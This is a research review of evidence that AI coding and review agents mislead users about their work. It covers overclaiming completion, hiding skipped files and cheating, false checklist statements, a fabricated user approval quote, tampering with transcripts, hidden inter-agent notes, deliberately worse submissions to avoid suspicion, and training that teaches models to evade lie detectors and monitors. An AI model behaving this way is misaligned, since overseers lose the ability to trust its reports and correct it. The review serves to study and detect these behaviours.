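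In another case, a model used an existing script to set up new development machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported that the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure when trying to use the machines, and the model acknowledged it when asked. Anyone who tried to use the machines would have discovered the failure, so this case doesn't fit the idea that models mislead only where nobody can check. But the failure was discovered only after the model's report, like the shopping assistant's false claims about televisions.

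The models also took shortcuts without disclosing them. Greenblatt had several copies of a model work on a task with a numerical score, and one got a much better score by cheating. The model that merged their work didn't clearly point this out, though it acknowledged the cheating immediately when asked. On some kinds of very hard tasks, Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

The models responded to criticism differently depending on who was checking. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, they often made up excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist. They were much more responsive to a human user, even when the user only hinted. Of everything in the account, this comes closest to a model adjusting to its checker. However, a human user can also give orders that an AI reviewer can't, so the difference may have nothing to do with what each can verify.

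Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct, clear and obviously intentional way. But one of Greenblatt's safeguards let a model stop only after it printed a statement that it had completed a checklist, and the model sometimes printed this statement when it was false. Greenblatt calls the false statement clearly a lie, so the difference between it and the kind of lie Greenblatt had not seen seems to be intent, which can't be determined from the transcripts alone.

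Greenblatt calls the overall tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that a model tries to look as if it has performed well across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other aims. Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. Such grading may have rewarded models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail and not mentioning that they had skipped them. This explanation is a guess based on the models' behaviour.

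Some of that behaviour may have an additional cause. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it reached the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. If training penalised long runs, or runs that exceeded the limit, the penalty would have favoured stopping early whether or not anyone could check the work. But a length penalty doesn't explain why the model didn't report that it had stopped early.

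Other users told Greenblatt that overselling was less of a problem in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, although Codex was also less competent at loosely specified or hard-to-check work.

### Files that agents never opened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what Greenblatt had described. They gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as checking a collection of mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files for each job fitted into every model's context window. The prompts asked the models to review every file and report how they had scoped the review.

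The researchers then compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. Despite this lenient rule, agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs, and 80% of the reports on these incomplete reviews were misleading. The table groups the results by developer.

| Models | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed full coverage | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
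| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 | 189 of 300 | 65% | 8% | 27% |
| OpenAI: three GPT-5.6 models | 219 of 300 | 48% | 45% | 6% |
| xAI: Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 244 of 400 | 61% | 14% | 25% |

These figures may help explain why some users found Codex more honest. OpenAI's models made fewer explicit false claims than Anthropic's, but they left gaps unmentioned far more often. A user who notices only false statements would prefer OpenAI's models, while one who wants to know what is missing would prefer Anthropic's. (The tests used newer models than the ones Greenblatt and the other users were comparing.)

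Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file.

Lack of skill does not explain these reports well, since any of the models can open a file. Within a developer's family, the more capable models were about as likely as the less capable ones to mislead once they had left a review incomplete. Some agents may not have known what they had missed, because they delegated part of the job to other agents. When the researchers required delegation, Claude models covered more files but misled more often about the reviews they still left incomplete. OpenAI's models misled in nearly all incomplete reviews, whether or not they delegated.

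Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. The test also doesn't vary whether users can check the agents' work. A user could find an unopened file with a simple search of the full record but not from the final report alone, and the agents had no reason to think that some users had the record and others didn't.

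### Reports from real coding sessions

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. It found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the work.

They classified 339 such claims, all from cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had then admitted the problem. Of these, 69% overstated the agent's success. One agent said its fix would ensure that certain database tables existed. After the user restarted the server and got the same errors, the agent discovered that its code discarded every command it was supposed to run. The agent may well have believed its claim, so the 37% includes honest mistakes as well as overselling.

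Users probably miss many of these claims. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and counted problems that developers had objected to. Yang and colleagues drew their challenged cases from 1,221 of its annotations about inaccurate reports. Even if each annotation came from a different session, they would cover only about 6% of sessions, far below 37%. The comparison is rough, because the two studies defined the problem differently and a developer may notice a false claim without objecting. We also can't learn much from challenged claims about misleading that users are unable to detect, the kind that matters most for blind spots.

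Agents sometimes make false claims even when their work succeeds. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared five models' claims of completion with evidence from their runs. The number of confirmed false claims ranged from 17 for Claude Opus to 55 for Claude Sonnet, and every model made some in runs that passed completely. In some cases, an agent claimed that all checks had passed when its own figures were below the required level. Hiding a failure therefore can't be the only reason for false reports, since a general habit of announcing success would also produce them.

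### What developers report about their own models

Developers' own figures can look much lower. Anthropic screens training episodes with a classifier that flags those whose final report contradicts what the model did. In environments shared by several models, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, one of the models Greenblatt found unreliable, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it would probably miss a summary like the one about an "additive approach".

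Anthropic also runs an automated audit in which another model scores each model's behaviour in about 4,100 simulated sessions. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models, and it invented or misrepresented inputs, such as files, tool results and users' messages, much less. But it scored about the same as other recent models for omitting important facts and for failing to disclose its own bad or lazy behaviour. Omissions are harder to catch than false claims, because an auditor can check a claim against the record but has to think of what is missing to notice an omission. We would expect improvement only where checking is easier if blind spots in evaluation teach models to mislead, but a few audit scores are weak evidence of this.

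The audit has little coverage of very long runs and of several agents working together, both common in Greenblatt's work. Anthropic lists these among its blind spots, along with impossible tasks. Greenblatt notes that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to, a rate similar to its predecessors'.

A model may also behave better in an audit because it recognises that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that this awareness seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Good audit results may therefore be weak evidence of how the model behaves when no one is checking its work.

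OpenAI has given the most direct support for the idea that grading causes models to mislead. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company said in 2025 that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI can inspect its own graders, so its explanation is better evidence than an outsider's inference that training rewards misleading where raters cannot see. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came later and still misled in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped part of a possible one.

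A few published incidents also show what the people in charge could have checked. In one case from Anthropic's internal use, Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and made up a quotation from the user. The user would have recognised the quotation as fake at once, but the automatic check accepted it. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

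OpenAI's agents have interfered with the records of their own actions. In 2026, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, agents that were supposed to run in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by METR, a research group that tests AI agents, which found that some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

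In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the host described another case, in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked a software package manager and used it to leave one another notes about tests. The evidence was available, but nobody looked for it, and people discovered this only after about a month, when the package manager failed. Both incidents involved agents in tests or internal use, and neither shows how the same agents report on ordinary work that users can easily check.

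### How the forecasts are doing

For the year after April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that this kind of misbehaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. Both forecasts are for tasks as demanding for the newer models as Greenblatt's tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

Eight months later, the misbehaviour has not been virtually eliminated. In the test by Smyth and colleagues, the newer Claude models misled in 73% of the reviews they left incomplete. In the August interview, Greenblatt still described current models as prone to increasingly sophisticated reward hacking.

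It is harder to tell whether the problem has been greatly reduced. The rate flagged by Anthropic's classifier fell by about two-thirds between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1, but this was on a fixed set of environments, which were presumably easier for the newer model. Smyth and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so their results can't show a trend either. The evidence so far makes the 45% forecast look somewhat optimistic and gives little basis for judging the 70% one.

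Greenblatt was much less hopeful about tasks where experts often disagree and programs can't help check the work, and thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist there. None of the measurements above covers such tasks, because researchers can't call an agent's report misleading unless they know what the agent did or achieved.

### Why harder tasks would produce the same pattern

Suppose for simplicity that models mislead only about work that has failed. Then

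share of misleading reports = chance of failing × chance of misleading after failing

The worry about blind spots concerns how often a model misleads after it fails, but difficulty also makes it fail more often. Suppose a model misleads after 60% of its failures, regardless of who is checking. If it fails 5% of easily checked tasks and 50% of hard-to-check ones, it will give misleading reports on 3% of the easily checked tasks and 30% of the hard-to-check ones. A user would see misleading reports ten times as often on hard-to-check work, even though the model doesn't respond to checking at all.

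Smyth and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking only at incomplete reviews. But difficulty can also affect the second factor, since a model that struggles with a task may also struggle to notice that it has failed. In the August interview, Greenblatt imagined models close to fully automating AI research and described them as worse at hard-to-verify tasks because of both poor training incentives and weaker ability. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that cheating is concentrated in its hardest tasks, and this finding fits either explanation.

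The models' admissions when asked are some evidence that they could recognise their failures. But a question such as "did it actually implement the refactor?" suggests that the answer is no. Greenblatt mentions that a model once, when told to look for issues, repeatedly asked where the issue was, although there wasn't one. A fair test would ask models that had finished the work the same question, to see how often they wrongly confessed.

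Even if models really are less honest on hard-to-check work, the difference need not come from rewards for misleading. Developers might correct a general habit of overselling only where they notice it, much as the safety training covered only chat. In that case, no grader would have preferred a misleading report, and fixing the graders' blind spots might be less urgent than correcting the habit more widely.

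Smyth and colleagues suggest another route, known as goal misgeneralisation. If the training tasks took so little effort that a model always did the work it reported, it would have received the same rewards whether its goal was to finish the work or to claim it had. The model could learn the second goal, and this would become apparent only in use, when finishing took more effort.

Finally, Greenblatt acknowledges that this experience is not a representative sample, and that unusual tasks and long autonomous runs probably made misbehaviour more common and more visible. The work also changed around when Opus 4.6 came out, which complicates comparisons between the two models. An opposite bias is that users find misleading reports more easily on work they can check, so the true difference between checked and unchecked work could be larger than anyone has noticed.

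### A comparison with difficulty held constant

An experiment could separate difficulty from checkability by changing only what the user can see. Researchers could let an agent work on a task until it fails, then make two copies of the run at that point. They would tell the agent in one copy that the user will receive the test results and the full log, and in the other that the user will receive only its final message. Both copies would have the same task, the same failure and the same information about it, so a consistent difference in honesty would have to come from the difference in checking.

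This would test whether a model takes account of what its user can verify, but not whether it relies on a cue such as a task's length or subject. Testing for such cues would require pairs of tasks that the model fails equally often, one reliably checked in training and the other not. To find out whether preference training caused the difference, researchers would also have to run the comparison on the model from before that training.

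None of the studies described here compared deployed models on easy and hard-to-check work. The closest is *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which tested how AI agents report progress on scripted tasks. When the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployed models. The amount of the task actually completed stayed the same, so difficulty can't explain the rise. But the researchers changed the agent's tools and responsibilities together, and didn't change what the user could check. An agent might also reasonably treat its own part as complete when another system is responsible for the last step.

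*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a test that would be easy to adapt to compare checked and unchecked work. In one type of task, the researchers asked an agent to work from a local file, disabled every tool that could read it, and checked whether the agent admitted that it couldn't do the job. According to Smyth and colleagues, agents in these tests concealed such obstacles and reported success. Because no agent can succeed, differences in skill at the task itself don't affect the results. Telling the agent in half of the runs that the user had already read the file would show whether it is more honest with someone who could spot a false report.

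## Evidence on what the model knows and aims at

If an agent were more honest with users who had already read the file, its honesty would depend on who could check its work. It might be responding to a cue learned in training, pursuing good ratings, or protecting a hidden goal. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by measuring what models know, reading their internal activity and stated reasoning, and changing what they believe about their graders. The results make ignorance a poor explanation in several cases. They also suggest that reinforcement learning made one OpenAI model more inclined to follow its grader in general. They neither establish scheming nor rule it out.

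### Four explanations of a false report

A model that wrongly reports success may be mistaken about what it did. It may instead have learned a habit of sounding successful, triggered by certain kinds of task. It may pursue approval in general, by working out what each grader will accept. Or it may be scheming, seeking approval only to serve a hidden goal.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the example of an AI that picks up trash to help distinguish a habit from the pursuit of approval. Training might strengthen circuits that make the AI grab any nearby trash, or a tendency to choose whatever the AI believes will earn reward. The AI grabs the trash in either case, but if it learned that grabbing trash no longer earned reward, only the tendency to follow reward would give it a reason to stop.

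| Explanation | If the model learns that a check is more likely | What else we would expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake | It repeats the claim, unless it also re-examines its work | It gives the same wrong answer to a neutral question |
| Habit | It repeats the claim, unless the prompt contains a cue that went with checking in training | The habit continues for a while after it stops earning approval |
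| Grader-seeking | It becomes more honest if the grader would penalise the falsehood | It adapts to new facts about the grader, even on unfamiliar tasks |
| Scheming | It becomes more honest while getting caught would endanger its goal | It gives up approval when its goal requires this |

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrate the same problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that whining gives its owner a false belief, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the second explanation is probably right.

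Such a test can distinguish a habit from behaviour that takes the checker into account, but it can't easily distinguish grader-seeking from scheming, because a model doing either would be more honest under better checks. A grader-seeker and a schemer would behave differently only when approval conflicts with the schemer's hidden goal, and a tester doesn't know what that goal might be.

### Whether claims follow beliefs

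Liang and colleagues tried to measure whether their shopping assistants still said what they believed. They first asked a model a multiple-choice question about a statement and recorded p, the probability it gave to the statement being true. They then recorded y, which is 1 if the model told the customer that the statement was true and 0 if it said that it was false. Liang and colleagues define the Bullshit Index as

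BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim across many statements. An index near 0 means that claims depend closely on beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they hardly depend on them at all.

For example, suppose a model considers four product features and gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

| What the model tells customers | Correlation r | Bullshit Index |
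| --- | --- | --- |
| The two likely features are present, the others absent | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All are present except the least likely one | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Only those at 0.9 and 0.2 are present | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| The two unlikely features are present, the others absent | −0.99 | 0.01 |

The model in the last row lies every time, but it has the same index as the honest one because the index doesn't depend on the sign of r. An honestly mistaken model also gets a low index, since its claims follow its wrong beliefs.

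Training on immediate customer feedback raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). For Llama-3-8B, the association between the assistant's claims and the information in its product list fell from 0.575 to 0.269, as measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association).

Liang and colleagues attribute this to a weaker commitment to reporting the truth rather than to confusion. Two of their other results support this explanation. After training, the assistant still denied the feature in 25.8% of cases where the list marked it absent, compared with 1.2% where the list marked it present, so it could evidently still use the list. Positive claims also increased most for features that the model considered unlikely.

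A high index doesn't show indifference to the truth. A salesperson who knows which features a product lacks, but says it has them whenever a customer wants them, would also produce a weak correlation between belief and claim. The result is evidence against an honest mistake, but it is equally consistent with a habit of saying yes and with calculated lying.

A belief measured by one question also may not carry over to a sales conversation. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the plain instruction probably changed what Gemini believed, so its answers weren't really lies. Such a change in belief seems less likely for a shopping assistant with a product list in its prompt, but a multiple-choice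 question can't rule it out.

### Checking knowledge before counting a lie

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) applies a stricter test of knowledge to each case. A model plays a customer-service agent for a company that would profit from denying customers something they are owed, such as a refund. Before the conversation, the same model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. A false claim in the conversation counts as a lie only if the model answered that question correctly.

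In the main condition, the agent had a private business objective but no instruction to lie. Among 18 models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 never lied in the scored cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 52% to 54% of them. When an agent denies an entitlement that it has just identified correctly, ignorance is unlikely to be the reason. The check doesn't cover other falsehoods, such as an invented fee or deadline.

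The benchmark also varied how much the simulated customers trusted the agent, and so how readily they verified its claims. Across the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, customers caught about 72% of lies when they started with low trust and 32% when they started with high trust. The rate of lying stayed near 38% whether customers started with low or high trust. However, the agents never saw the customer's trust level and could only infer it from the conversation, so this result doesn't show how they would behave if they knew that a customer was going to check.

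The benchmark also doesn't show that preference training taught these models to lie. In small follow-up experiments, training towards honesty reduced lying under the business incentive, but training that favoured the company didn't significantly increase it.

### What probes found inside models

Wen and colleagues looked for signs of deception in their programming model's internal activity by adapting a probe that had worked on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The original probe's makers recorded the model's activity for the answers "yes" and "no" to a single question, whether it was a helpful AI. They took the difference and measured how strongly the activity during other responses pointed in the direction of that difference. Wen and colleagues added a small neural network, tried many settings and reported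 the best result.

The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50%. The original method had scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent, but even the improved probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with two simple tests.

The model may have had no deceptive state for a probe to find. It had learned to write programs that passed simple tests, and it may not have known which of them would fail harder ones. If so, a probe looking for an intention to deceive could not have identified the incorrect programs. The sleeper agent was different because a trigger switched it into a distinct mode, which could leave a clear internal trace. Smith and colleagues question whether even the sleeper agent's behavior counts as strategic deception, since the model may just be carrying out a trained response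 to the trigger.

The probe may also have missed something. A model could recognise that a program handles only simple inputs without its activity resembling what occurs when it denies being a helpful AI. The probe's success on one artificial model gives little reason to trust a negative result on another. A useful next step would be to check whether any probe can predict from the model's activity which of its programs will fail the full set of tests. If one could, the model probably had some information about its own errors, but this would not show that it intended to hide that information.

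Newer probes seem to perform better, but they don't always examine the model that made the false statement. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe reached an AUROC of 0.979 at detecting runs in which a Gemini agent falsified something. With false alarms limited to 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of these runs, and with a 1% limit, it caught 18.9%. The probe read the activity of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed the transcripts. It could help an auditor find falsehoods, but it provides little evidence of what Gemini knew or intended.

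### What models write in their reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may give more direct evidence of their aims. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy model with 10% gameable users, then gave it a private scratchpad. Its reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when the researchers had written the case to make that argument as difficult as possible, and it sometimes misread the case to do so. The model often expressed a willingness to manipulate users, supposedly for their own benefit, and in rare cases it stated a harmful aim without that excuse.

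Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the model seemed to construct reasons for whatever training had rewarded. They speculate that the model had internalized the justifications it gave users and begun using them in its private reasoning. They also warn that the written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the advice.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied how such reasoning develops. They used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B Instruct tendencies such as complying with harmful requests or preferring risky choices, then told it to follow written principles that required the opposite. In all five settings, the model broke the principles more and more often and gave increasingly strained justifications. In one trace, the model argued that writing a racist essay would help society by making people angry enough to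 seek change.

Howe and Carroll point out that a trace can accurately record a model's reasoning and still mislead, because the model may be reasoning towards a fixed conclusion. Some traces also misled a small model used as a monitor. It correctly flagged certain answers as breaking the principles when given only the answers, but approved them when also given the reasoning. A stronger monitor made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

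A benevolent explanation is weak evidence of good intent. An explicit plan to deceive is better evidence of bad intent, but a model may have such a plan without stating it. Smith and colleagues note that labelling every response without a stated plan as honest would miss these cases.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One can change a model's beliefs and see how it behaves, instead of asking for its reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3. It defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards, which the table above calls grader-seeking.

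The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and transcripts, that presented the grader's preferences as established facts. If the prompt had simply stated these preferences, the model might have disbelieved them or treated them as a test. The documents described what graders and other parties wanted, but not how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

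Early attempts revealed a complication. A model that learns that graders like double quotation marks in code may assume that users like them too, and may then use them to please the users. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of beliefs. In one copy, the grader prefers some feature f and users prefer its alternative. In the other, the preferences are reversed. With R for how often a copy uses f,

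gap = R(grader prefers f, users don't) − R(users prefer f, the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Other versions replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. To check the method, the researchers trained separate models to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests but had some trouble with the model trained to please users.

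They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. The gaps between two parties changed much less when neither was the grader. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

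The researchers also used beliefs about honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
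| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In one transcript that the researchers selected as an example, the late checkpoint wrote that its plan was explicit deception and then carried it out, so a mistake can't explain that case.

A collection of local habits can't easily explain the wider pattern either. A habit of skipping difficult tests, for instance, wouldn't lead a model to change its quotation marks when it learns what graders like. Højmark and colleagues found further evidence in two models that had learned to cheat by editing tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On short coding tasks, this training increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from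 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to cheat in one way seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

General grader-seeking is therefore a serious alternative to local habits as an explanation for misleading work. If a model has a separate habit for each kind of task, developers can correct the habits one at a time. But if it adapts to whatever it believes about the grader, correcting one trick may only teach it that this grader now notices that trick.

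The study doesn't show that o3 was honest only where a grader could catch dishonesty, because the documents changed what the grader rewarded but not what it could see. A closer test would use documents in which graders read full logs for one kind of task and only the final report for another, and would swap the two kinds of task in a second copy.

The upward trend also comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the trend. The models may really differ, but Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could come from a poor setup.

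Using probes, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 had distinct internal representations of training environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and that the difference grew during training. Højmark and colleagues summarise this work, which also found that suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. This is some of the best evidence that a model can tell exploitable grading from sound grading. However, a person wouldn't necessarily miss a misleading answer in an environment where the automatic grader is exploitable.

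### Why intent is hard to rule out

A model can take a checker into account without scheming. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. This was neither a mistake nor a simple habit, but the model would have behaved the same way whether it was trying to avoid a penalty on that one task or to protect a longer-term goal. The contrastive method can't separate these possibilities either, since it doesn't distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else.

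What looks like careful concealment can also have a simple cause. Smith and colleagues discuss a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically in its summaries, which got past the monitor. The summaries alone don't show whether it planned this to hide its bias or just learned to write more critically about some people.

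The best way to test whether a model is following a plan to mislead is to change one relevant fact at a time, such as what the monitor can read, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as that plan would require. But a model that detects the experiment may behave as it predicts the tester wants. Admissions of incomplete work don't rule out a plan either, because a model protecting a hidden goal might also admit that its work is incomplete once the user seems to know.

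Detectors can't yet establish whether a model misleads strategically. Testing them requires clear examples of strategic deception and of honesty, which Smith and colleagues argue are lacking because labelling them already requires knowing what a model believes and intends. A negative result from a probe is therefore only as convincing as the evidence that the probe works on the kind of deception in question. If a model's honesty changes when it learns an unfamiliar fact about its grader, that is good evidence that its behaviour is not a simple habit. If nothing changes, the model may have no plan to mislead, but it may also have disbelieved the fact or recognised the test.

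## What happens when raters are given better checks

Better checks usually make models mislead less, as we would expect if models mislead because raters miss things. But an imperfect check can leave a model misleading in whatever way still passes. Hindsight feedback made shopping assistants far more honest, while filtering by an AI judge stopped false claims about bookings but not the gentler steering that the judge missed. Critiques written for raters help them find flaws, but the studies showing this did not test models trained on the raters' improved verdicts.

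The simplest improvement is a stronger grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel of stronger models on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. The stronger grader reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. The model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200, while the model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end of training. Reducing the gaps in grading therefore seems to have helped task performance.

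### Lie detectors that decide who checks an answer

Having experts check every answer would cost too much. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested a cheaper arrangement called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector). A detector is applied to the model's internal activity for each response. An expert labels the responses flagged as likely lies, and a cheaper labeller handles the rest. The detector affects training only by determining which labeller rates each response.

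A formula stood in for both kinds of labeller, so no people took part. The researchers built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, an honest answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The researchers trained the lie detector on 5% of the examples, using the correct labels. For the rest, the formula valued an undetected lie at 2, an honest answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. As a result, the simulated labellers chose the lie over the honest answer about 73% of the time when the detector missed it and about 12% of the time when the detector caught it.

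The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these preferences, using either GRPO or DPO.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the dataset | Deceptive responses after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detector accuracy. Cundy and Gleave think the two methods differ because GRPO, unlike DPO, gives the model direct feedback on which of its own lies succeed.

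The 93% is much worse than the detector's accuracy alone would predict. If the detector caught every lie with the same probability d, lying would earn 2(1 − d) − d, or 2 − 3d, on average. Honesty earns 1, so it would be the better strategy once d exceeded one third. A detector that catches 57% of lies should then be more than accurate enough to favour honesty. It probably missed certain kinds of lies consistently, and training favoured those lies. Consistent with this, the trained models got past the detector used in their training almost every time they lied.

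A more accurate detector seems to reduce lying by leaving so few undetected lies in the data that the reward model doesn't learn to prefer them. The incentive to lie remains, because an undetected lie still earns more than the truth. When the researchers gave the reward model the exact rewards to learn from, the language models trained with it generally lied more at the same detector accuracy.

The KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its starting point, mattered most when the detector was moderately accurate. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of responses. At about 90% accuracy, the strength of the penalty made much less difference.

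So an accurate detector leaves fewer lies undetected, while a poor one mostly shifts the model toward lies the detector misses. How much using a detector hurts task performance is unknown, because DolusChat records whether an answer is honest but not how good it is.

### Larger models and unfamiliar lies

A larger model might be easier for a detector to read, but its reward model might also be better at learning what the cheap labeller misses. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested which effect is stronger. They used Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion, and adjusted the KL penalty so that training moved every model about equally far from its starting point.

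With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the dataset, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The researchers measured this with the same threshold for every model, so the 14% is not the share that the detector used in training would have missed. The decline was robust when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and less certain below that.

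Better detection only partly explains why larger models lied less after training. With less accurate detectors, the reward models of larger systems preferred undetected lies more strongly than those of smaller systems did. But larger models lied less before reinforcement learning started, and the KL penalty kept them near that starting point. Across the experiments, how often a model lied before this training usually predicted its final rate of deception about as well as the reward model's preference for lies did. The improvement with size may therefore shrink if training lets models move further from their starting point.

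Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a cheaper version that rejects every flagged response instead of sending it to an expert. When the detector was accurate, this version produced roughly 10% to 20% undetected deception, about as little as the full method. But it also rejects honest answers that the detector flags by mistake, which becomes common when the detector was trained on the wrong data.

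A detector trained on DolusChat and set to catch 90% of lies wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama responses and 1.9% of honest Qwen responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and at least 43% for Qwen. Sending all the flagged responses to experts would cancel most of the savings. Rejecting them didn't make the models more deceptive, even when the detector flagged about half of all honest responses. Discarding that many honest responses could still make a model less useful, but the researchers didn't measure other abilities.

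Detectors also miss unfamiliar kinds of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to answer whether they had lied, using examples from half of their lie categories. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those categories but only reached 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. These detectors worked differently from FAR.AI's, so the numbers don't carry over directly. But developers have few training examples of the lies that raters miss, so a detector could be weakest on those lies.

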